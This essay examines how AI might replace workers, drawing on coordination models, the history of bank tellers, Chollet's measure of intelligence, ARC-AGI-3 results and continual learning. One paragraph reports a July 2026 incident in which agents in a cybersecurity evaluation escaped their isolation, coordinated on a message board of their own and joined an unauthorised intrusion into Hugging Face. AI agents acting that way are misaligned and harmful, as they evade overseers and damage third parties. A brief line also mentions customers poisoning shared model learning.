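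By the same formula, replacing one coder with a copy cuts the team's output from 91 units to about 80, a fall of 12 per cent, even though the coder and the copy have almost the same solo score. Replacing the coordinator instead cuts output by about 3 per cent, even though the copy's solo score is 69 per cent higher than hers. At the old wages and prices, an employer would still replace the coordinator, because the firm would save 1.41 in pay and lose only about 0.92 in sales. Competition from the copies therefore pushes her wage down until replacing her is no longer profitable.

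### When the AI gets better

Imas and colleagues then improve the AI's task skills and its coordination separately. They add a niche market whose buyers want at most 200 units, alongside a large market that can absorb far more. A person who leaves these firms altogether earns the outside wage of 0.25.

| AI | Task skill | Coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
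| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

The supercompetent AI is better than every person at both coding and writing. Each copy makes about 35 units, against 13.8 for a specialist in a team of six, so a firm will hire the specialist only if she accepts a wage of about 0.39. The coordinators move into AI firms, where a small improvement in coordination now raises the output of very productive copies, and they come to earn more than the specialists. AI firms stay at about seven copies because greater skill makes a firm more productive but doesn't make it worth expanding.

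Once coordination exceeds 1, each copy produces more as the firm grows, without limit. A single giant AI firm then takes over the large market, even if its copies are mediocre at the tasks. The specialists keep their jobs only in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm to use its advantage. One of the two coordinators loses her job because the AI is now better at the work she was hired to do. Imas and colleagues don't expect a real economy to end up with one firm, because regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity would probably prevent it.

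People keep their jobs in most of these cases partly because they will work for very little. If they could get 1 elsewhere, nobody would accept 0.39 or 0.48. Imas and colleagues raise the outside wage to 1 and trace two ways in which the specialists lose their jobs. (The coordinators are already out of work in both.)

In one case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. People and copies of the AI work in the same firm, which gradually replaces the specialists until the last one leaves when skill reaches about 3.3. In the other case, task skill stays at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80. By the time coordination nears 0.852, the specialists work in human-only firms that compete with AI-only firms. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches 0.852, when a copy becomes as productive as a member of a human team, and then they all lose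 their jobs at once. At that point, the AI is less than half as good at coding as a human coder and worse at coordinating than a human coordinator.

The only early sign is a fall in wages from 1.14 to 1 as the threshold approaches. Imas therefore expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment. A test that waits for employers to replace workers would detect no replacement for most of this period, then detect all of it at once.

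### What drives the result

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Many of the numbers, including the outside wage and the price of a copy, are illustrative, and some of the choices strongly affect the results.

The result depends most on what "average" means. The AI's competence of 1.69 is the average of fourteen solo scores, which are low because each person is weak at something. If the AI instead had the average human skill at each task, it would score 62/14 = 4.43 at both coding and writing. Its competence would also be 4.43, and seven copies would produce exactly as much as the human team. People would still have jobs at an outside wage of 0.25, but a specialist would earn only about 1.06, barely more than the cost of a copy. Both versions of the AI could be described as matching the average worker, but human teams have a large advantage only over the one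 that matches people's average solo performance.

The model also allows only one kind of AI. A firm that could rent one AI good at coding and another good at writing would benefit from combining them as it does from combining people. Developers already train different AIs, and a single AI can be given different tools and instructions, so the AIs on a real team may differ more than the copies in the model do.

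The model treats a mixed firm's coordination as the average of its members', so teams of people and AI work more smoothly in it than they sometimes do in practice. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes an MIT experiment with CheXpert, a tool that reads medical scans. The tool did better than two thirds of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was not. The tool also could not replace them, because it could not use the patient histories and conversations they rely on. CheXpert is old by AI standards, but it is a clear example of a system that beat the average worker at a job's central task and still could not take over the job.

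AI may also improve coordination among people, which Imas and colleagues hold fixed. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that makes it easier to coordinate inside a firm, so that each manager can supervise more people. In the fourteen-person example, raising the specialists' coordination from 0.75 to 0.85 would increase the output of each member of a balanced team from 13.8 to about 17, and human firms would stay competitive with AI for longer.

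Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Toby Ord that the output of current AI agents working together grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At that rate, ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. A giant AI firm would need a power above 1, meaning that output grows faster than the number of agents. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents.

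Imas and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up their own message board. Some 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks. But it is also evidence that agents can coordinate without a human organiser, though not yet on the work they are assigned.

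### Jobs whose tasks depend on each other

Complementary skills also matter inside a single job. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb study jobs in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply to give the quality of the result, so one badly done task ruins it. The name refers to the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. If the firm gives some of them to a machine of a given quality, she has more time for the rest.

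Suppose the nine tasks of the receptionist at the dental practice take equal time, and the quality of each starts at 1 and is proportional to the time she spends on it. If software takes over bookings, payments and reminders, she can spend 50 per cent more time on each of the other six. Those six then contribute a factor of 1.5^6, or about 11.4, to the product of the nine qualities. If the software's quality is q, the product is q^3 × 11.4, which is greater than 1 when q is above 0.44, so the practice can gain even if the software is less than half as good at its three tasks as she was.

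This exaggerates the benefit, since few people greet patients 50 per cent better when given 50 per cent more time. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the software has to be two thirds as good as she was. In either case, partial automation makes her more valuable. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that whether the practice then needs more receptionists or fewer depends on demand. The practice may hire if better and cheaper service brings in many more patients, but it can manage with fewer staff if the number of patients hardly changes.

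A firm has a stronger incentive to automate a worker's last remaining task than an earlier one. Imas gives the example of a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate a task. If the worker has nineteen other tasks, the firm still has to employ her afterwards, but if it is her last task, the firm saves her whole salary. He therefore worries more about lorry drivers and warehouse staff, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants, who score higher on the usual measures of exposure to AI. A commenter on the essay suggests that consultants may become more and more valuable until their value suddenly falls. In Restrepo's model of the transition, wages similarly drop when the last task is automated.

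However, an employer can eliminate a job before AI can do all of its tasks. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how to group the steps of production into jobs. A firm may give AI a step that comparative advantage would normally assign to a person if AI also does the steps before and after it. The dental practice could also regroup tasks, by giving the receptionist's last two to a nurse. The receptionist's job would then disappear even though no AI could do all of it, so counting lost jobs would overstate what the AI can do.

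### Bank tellers and toll collectors

Cash machines are the standard example of automation that did not destroy an occupation. According to Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, which summarises an essay by David Oks, a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. Yet CIO's *AGI skepticism* (2026) reports that the number of American tellers rose from 268,300 in 1970 to 608,000 in 2006. The usual explanation is that branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell from about 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

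Multiplying those figures gives 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93, or slightly fewer urban tellers than before. The new branches roughly made up for the machines but did not create a boom in teller jobs, which is a more modest claim than people often make. It fits the findings of the economist James Bessen, who collected the data. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports his finding that teller numbers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines arrived.

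Teller employment has since fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 jobs in 2025, which is 44 per cent below the 2006 figure, and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. The bureau attributes the decline to banks closing branches because customers who bank online visit them less. Oks makes the same argument about the smartphone. The cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks but left the branch as it was, whereas mobile banking made the branch unnecessary for many customers. Teller jobs were therefore lost without anyone building a machine that could do everything a teller does. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, thinks AI is still in its "ATM phase".

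Toll collectors fared worse than bank tellers. CIO lists 28 full-time jobs lost at the Golden Gate Bridge, 190 on Florida's Turnpike and 400 on the Massachusetts Turnpike after electronic tolling arrived. Collecting tolls was nearly all that a toll collector did, and cheaper collection did not bring new roads that needed staff. These differences in the job and the market explain the outcome better than the kind of machine does, since Autor and Manyika class both cash machines and electronic toll takers as tools that work without oversight.

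Cash machines could handle only a few simple transactions, so tellers still had plenty to do. A machine that could do all of a teller's tasks would have left tellers in the same position as toll collectors, however many branches the banks opened. The tellers' history therefore doesn't support CIO's inference that most jobs will survive and that full AGI is "likely a fantasy".

### Early evidence from employers

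Recent employment figures are consistent with Imas and colleagues' emphasis on coordination. In the studies they review, junior employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by between 7.7 and 19 per cent because firms hire fewer beginners, while senior employment and pay have held steady or risen. Their explanation is that AI comes closest to matching beginners' abilities, whereas senior staff are still better at coordinating. On online freelance platforms, where coordination matters least, the number of jobs and earnings fell after AI arrived.

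This does not prove that coordination is the reason, since senior staff also know more about their field and their employer. The explanation fits less well with evidence from start-ups built around AI. They employ 25 per cent fewer people than other start-ups founded at the same time, and both managers and beginners make up a smaller share of their staff, so some of the coordinating work may be disappearing too.

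It is unclear how long senior staff will keep their advantage. Directing and reviewing are tasks too, and a model that improves at them would take them over in the same way.

### Would a full substitute coordinate as well?

One reply to Imas and colleagues is that if an AI cannot organise a team or check its work, it is not yet a full substitute for human workers, so their example is weak evidence of what happens when a full substitute arrives. Cunningham's definition of AGI covers every task that people do, including coordinating and reviewing.

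The reply holds in the model if the AI is both good enough and cheap enough. Imas and colleagues prove that firms will employ no people if the AI costs no more than people's outside wage and beats every possible combination of people in every ability. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are hard to meet. In the fourteen-person example, the AI would need to score above 9 at coding, 9 at writing and 0.97 at coordination, which are the scores of the best person in each role and far above the average. The superintelligent AI in the table exceeds all three scores, but the twelve specialists still have jobs because a copy of it costs four times the outside wage.

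A person might keep a coordinating role for reasons other than skill. Somebody has to decide what the firm is for, and the law may require a human signature. These roles could employ far fewer people than coordination does today. Oks, in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, sees no reason why fully automated organisations would have to involve people at all.

The reply also doesn't justify using "as good as the average worker" as a threshold. A full substitute is certain to replace workers if it is cheap enough, but the AI that put all twelve specialists out of work at once had a task skill of only 4. Displacement depends on how an AI coordinates, what it costs and what people can earn elsewhere, so an AI may displace everyone while falling well short of a full substitute, or nobody even if it is well above the average worker.

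A trial of one AI in one job would miss much of this. Ng's call-centre test could show that a system learns the work and handles calls well, but not whether a thousand copies could run the call centre. Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows as identical copies are added, with the compute for each copy held constant. They also propose that statisticians compare what firms spend on staff with what they spend on AI, and record whether people lose work within firms that use both people and AI or because AI-only competitors drive their employers out of business.

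## Could every job be automated without general intelligence?

A firm that rents one AI for coding and another for writing doesn't need either to be general. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, applies this idea to the whole economy. He imagines "replacing every single job one job at a time", with a separate specialised system for each. He thinks this would be impressive but would not show the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

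He criticises the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, and a version he recalls in which AGI would do 80 per cent of economically valuable work. He agrees that such a milestone would matter economically and socially, but he regards defining AGI this way as a retreat from what researchers used to mean by it, an intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's. Machines could also score well under Nilsson's rule without that kind of intelligence.

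RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, forecasts in *Myth* (2026) that collections of narrow systems will displace workers whether or not anyone builds AGI. A robot that folds laundry only has to fold laundry well. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but it can do nothing else. RethinkX also expects people to operate robots remotely whenever the onboard AI can't handle a task, so in the early years some of the general intelligence would still come from a person.

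### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that we can't draw the same conclusion about a machine, because its developers can give it skill at any fixed task by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

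His extreme example is a lookup table that stores the right action for every situation in its data and, in a new situation, uses the action for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, though it has almost no ability to generalise. OpenAI Five, a real system, trained on 45,000 years of play at the game *Dota 2* and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

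Chollet attributes intelligence to the developers when they supply the knowledge. An engineer who studies an IQ test question and writes a program to solve it has shown her own intelligence, but the program has none. A fair test must therefore use tasks that are new to both the developers and the system.

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

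(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, averaged over the ways its training might go. Chollet then averages over all the tasks of interest, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started, and experience is the relevant new information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It measures how much of the solution remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles its training examples perfectly.

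Suppose three systems process claims for a parcel insurer equally well, each with a skill of 1. The first two have priors of 0.1 and face a difficulty of 0.5. One learns the work from 0.4 units of experience and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs many lessons repeated, so it uses 0.9 units and scores 0.5. The third comes with a complete claims program written by its engineers. It has nothing left to work out, so its difficulty is 0 and it scores 0, even though it would serve the insurer equally well.

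On this measure, Marcus's collection of finished systems would score close to zero even if it ran the whole economy. Nobody can calculate the full formula exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest possible program for each task, which no general procedure can find. Chollet offers the measure as a guide to designing tests and does not claim that it is the only correct definition of intelligence.

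Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that calling human-like intelligence "general" is inconsistent, because people are good only at the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for. This is mostly a dispute about the word, since they too would measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They also think AI can be extremely useful without being general.

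A more serious objection is that the collection as a whole can do every job, so perhaps it should count as one general system. Chollet's approach suggests testing this by giving the collection a task that nobody anticipated.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and solving it requires only basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, that nearly everyone has.

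The current version of the ARC-AGI benchmark consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two could complete it the first time they saw it.

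The score for each level is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed, divided by the number the AI needed, then squared. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. The number of actions stands in for the experience term in Chollet's formula. The score has no term for priors, so the test depends on the games being so unfamiliar that prior knowledge is of little use.

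When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5 per cent. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves) and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning state, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The gap comes from memory, because with the standard harness the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising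 old material instead of deleting it, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

Astra's other results fit this explanation. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent however much reasoning it did before each move. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, and it did better with no private reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little. Perhaps it did more of its reasoning in the visible notes when it couldn't reason privately.

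The higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike the custom harnesses that the foundation warns about. One of those harnesses raised another model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on a second. The lower score measures how well a model manages when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass that way too.

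With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. A collection of finished specialists could not have produced this result, so it is evidence of the kind of ability Marcus and Chollet are asking for. It also makes Chollet's 2019 description of deep learning as close to a very large lookup table look out of date.

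Astra's ARC-AGI score is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it appears. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that such tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Developers can also increase a model's skill by training it on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC-AGI tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The games in the third test have fixed rules and goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

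Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to Astra's release by declaring that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test.

Efficient learning can still be expensive. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, whereas the human testers received about $13 a game before bonuses. That difference would matter a great deal to an employer, though it hardly matters to somebody looking for general intelligence.

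### When the list of jobs changes

Marcus's thought experiment works best if the list of jobs stays fixed while engineers automate them, but in practice the list keeps changing. Autor, Chin and colleagues (*New Frontiers*, 2022) estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of the detailed list of job titles that the Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers. For example, the bureau added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

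The 60 per cent figure is probably too high. The bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5 per cent of its workers were doing new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) used workers' own descriptions of their jobs instead, and found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970. The older method implies about one in three. It may be more accurate over longer periods, because the number of workers with a new title takes time to grow.

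A new job title also doesn't have to mean very different work. Autor and colleagues point out that a solar photovoltaic electrician is still an electrician. Work can change a lot while the title stays the same, as when online booking changed what dental receptionists do all day.

Marcus's argument depends on how fast new work appears compared with how fast somebody can automate it. Suppose that 2 per cent of tasks are new each year and that engineers take three years to build a specialised system for a new task. The tasks that appeared in the past three years have no system yet, so about 6 per cent of work is not automated at any given time. If engineers need only three weeks, that share falls to about 0.1 per cent.

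The table repeats the calculation for other rates of change. A steady turnover of 1.2 per cent a year would produce the 60 per cent estimate between 1940 and 2018, and 0.4 per cent would produce the 18.3 per cent figure. The 10 per cent row represents a world in which AI makes work change much faster.

| Tasks that are new each year | Uncovered if a system takes three years | Six months | Three weeks |
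|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1.2% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 2% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 27% | 5% | 0.6% |

The 6 per cent of work that slow builders leave uncovered would equal the work of about 10 million people in the United States, so they would never replace every worker. Output could still rise about seventeenfold before the shortage of people stopped it, if the uncovered work is a bottleneck with the same elasticity of one half as in the earlier example of remote and physical work. It could rise further if displaced workers moved into the new tasks. Marcus is therefore right that specialised systems could have an enormous economic effect without any of them being general.

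### Who builds the specialised systems?

Keeping the share of tasks not yet automated near zero requires somebody to learn each new task within weeks and build a working system to do it. If human engineers do this, they supply the general intelligence, and their own jobs remain, so machines have not replaced every worker.

If an AI builds the narrow programs, the collection includes a system that can take on an unfamiliar job and produce a program that does it well. Chollet's formal definition fits this case. It separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill programs" it produces, and attributes intelligence to the first. An employer might see only thousands of narrow programs, but the AI that built them would be a fast learner, much like the educable system that Nilsson wanted. Automating every job has to include automating the job of building these programs, and Marcus's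 example leaves open who does that.

Marcus could reply that a builder may be fast without being an efficient learner. A company with enough computers can run many copies of a simulation at once to compress thousands of years of practice into far less time, as OpenAI did with *Dota 2*. Skill gained this way would keep up with new work as well as skill acquired efficiently, provided that somebody can simulate the work and score the results automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar limit on the reasoning models available in early 2026, which could automate a field if they already had enough knowledge of it and could get exact feedback on their answers.

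Some new work meets those conditions, and some is so close to old work that an existing system would need only a small update. New work calls for an efficient learner when it is unfamiliar, has few records of anyone doing it, and gives slow or ambiguous feedback. For example, a hospital that creates a job resolving conflicts between its doctors' diagnoses and its software's has no archive of past cases on which to train a system. The census titles do not show how much new work is like this.

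A fixed list of jobs could be automated without general intelligence, but automating work as it changes requires either the AI doing the work or whoever builds it to learn quickly. A tester who wants to use jobs to detect general intelligence should pick ones that appeared after the developers finished the system, and record how much human engineers helped it.

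## Does the test leave out learning on the job?

A worker-replacement test includes on-the-job learning only if it lasts long enough for a new employee to get good at the job. On-the-job learning, which machine-learning researchers call continual learning, is the ability to improve lastingly at a role by doing it and getting feedback. It takes more than skill-acquisition efficiency, since a system might work out an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves but retain nothing the next day.

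### What a deployed model keeps

A language model's skills and knowledge are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Developers usually stop adjusting them before release, so every customer uses the same weights, and using the model at work doesn't change them.

The model can still learn within a session. It does better when its context, the limited amount of text it can read at once, includes examples and corrections. Suppose the dentist tells the receptionist that Mr Hughes needs a double appointment because he panics. She will probably still remember months later. A model doing her job can follow the instruction while it remains in the context, but it will start the next session without it unless a person or some software has saved a note.

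*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this kind of learning, expresses the difference in a formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the surrounding software stores (such as memory files and written procedures), e is new experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. If the weights are fixed, the result is (θ, s′), so only the stored files can change. A new employee may also keep a notebook, but her brain changes too, and she could not write down everything she learns. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) likewise divides recent methods into those that train the model together with its stored experience and those that keep the model fixed.

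### Ways to add learning

The simplest remedy is a longer context. A model that could read a record of everything since its first day would lose nothing. But in the standard design, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, add that a very long context can overload the model's attention, and that the method fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

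Software can save space by periodically replacing the record with a summary, but the summary may omit something that matters later. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed improvements he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reasons for them.

Another method is to store selected lessons outside the model and put them back into the context for later tasks. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM uses in its own products. The system extracts one to three short lessons from the record of each task and merges similar ones into guidelines. The lessons address recurring mistakes, such as mishandling results that arrive in several pages or looking up the wrong person. Supplying the full set of 191 guidelines raised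 DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate by 9.5 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and strong models kept improving as the researchers added more.

Stored lessons are easier to share than an employee's experience. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that they remained useful when researchers moved them from one model to another, so a company could give all its agents what one of them had learned. However, they can contain only what somebody can put into words, and they help only if the software retrieves the right one at the right moment.

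Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights. Developers may give the model examples to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning can teach skills that are hard to describe, but it requires good examples or a reliable way of scoring, and the model stops improving when the training ends.

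Further training can also damage what the model could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They have known since 1989 that training a neural network on a second task can overwrite what it learned from the first. They can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, or by training a small set of extra weights (an adapter) and leaving the rest alone. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a stake in this.

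The most ambitious option is to keep training the model on its own experience at work. If all copies shared the results, what one copy learned at one insurer could improve the work of copies at all the others. Sharing would also let a malicious customer plant behaviour that spreads to everyone else, as Patel warns in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026).

Giving each customer separate weights would contain that risk, but it could be very expensive. Chips run a model efficiently only when they process many requests with the same weights at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and thinks an individual with private weights might need over a hundred times as much computing per request. A large bank could generate enough requests to avoid the extra computing, but a dental practice could avoid it only if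 an adapter was enough to hold what the model had learned there.

### Patel's argument

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated their work five out of ten, which he thought impressive, but it did not get better with practice. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions improved, but it lost this understanding of his style by the end of the session. His human editors became extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked.

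He compares prompting a model to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying the same piece for the first time. No beginner will play well from reading the notes, however good they become.

Patel concluded that less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in June 2025. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that even if progress stalled, companies could easily collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years, and that doing so would be worthwhile.

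The two forecasts are partly about different things. Bricken was talking about tasks, and Patel agreed that AI would take over many of those. Patel's figure is for employment, and he expected most jobs to survive because he thought a system that could not build up context could not work as an employee. Nobody can check either forecast, because both were about what would happen if AI progress stopped, and it did not.

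Patel took the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable, which is that nobody has to build "schleppy training loops" for every small part of their job. The biologist's lab prepares its slides in its own way, and next month it will need her to do a different task.

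Whether Patel is right depends on what a training loop costs. Suppose the lab spends $2,500 a year on 50 hours of spotting macrophages, and a custom classifier would cost $20,000. The lab would need eight years to get its money back, and a change in how it prepares slides might make the classifier useless before then. If an AI could build the classifier for $200, the lab would recover the cost in about a month.

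Patel also saw a contradiction in AI companies paying for many practice environments to teach models skills such as using web browsers or building financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this was pointless if models would soon learn such skills at work, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. An obvious reply is that teaching every copy a common skill once is cheaper than having each customer teach it. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills specific to one company, which he thinks most jobs need.

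He rejected slow adoption as the main reason companies were not using AI more widely. An AI that could learn like a person would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already worked well. He quoted Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because employers have designed their jobs, offices and contracts for people.

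### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, treats learning as part of the goal. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his conversation with Patel, in which he said that the term "AGI" led people to imagine a finished mind that can already do everything. By that standard a human is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes his alternative, a "super intelligent 15-year-old" who is an eager student but does not know very much.

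Patel contrasted this with OpenAI's Charter, which he remembered as describing a system that can do every job. He asked whether Sutskever meant a mind that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever said yes. Such a mind would join an organisation much as a person does and go through a period of trial and error.

Such a system might fail the Charter's test at release because it would still be a beginner at most occupations. A few years later, after its copies had worked as programmers, doctors and clerks, it could pass, even if nobody had changed how it learns. That delay would be a problem for someone who wants to detect general intelligence as soon as it is released, but not for someone looking for economic change.

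### A memory score of zero

Hendrycks and colleagues measured memory separately from other abilities. They define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult and divide human cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The researchers' website still listed no newer model in August 2026.

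The memory questions resemble ordinary office requests, such as naming somebody the system met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call the memory deficit a form of "amnesia". They regard long contexts and document searches as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another.

*A bad definition of AGI* objects that a score of zero on the memory questions was unsurprising, because the testers had turned off external tools. Whether this was fair depends on the test's purpose. A psychologist measuring a person's memory would take away her notebook, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to compare machines with people on the same terms. An employer, though, would let both people and machines keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a predictor of automation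 and have a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour economically obsolete.

The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Simple addition would give 90 per cent to a system that scored zero for memory storage and was perfect at everything else. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers averages that do not let strengths make up for weaknesses like this. One of them, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces GPT-5's total from 57 per cent to zero. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 49 per cent. The geometric mean is therefore useful for detecting a missing ability, but it exaggerates small gains near zero.

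A system can also remember yesterday's conversation without getting better at its job. Even with perfect recall, it could make the same mistake every week.

### Replies to Patel

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Patel's June essay almost line by line in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thought many of Patel's problems came from how Patel was using the models. He suggested that if a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and start every session with it. A programmer who wants Claude Code to keep an improvement could explain the reason for it in a code comment, as programmers already do for one another.

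Mowshowitz also questioned the saxophone comparison, because the teacher of a language model can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as she likes, supply hundreds of thousands of words of notes, and build tools. He was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. That seems right, but the program would do nothing else, so it is another example of the custom work that Patel says human employees make unnecessary. Patel's comparison is more persuasive for skills that people can't put into words than for the claims rules of a parcel insurer, which somebody could write down.

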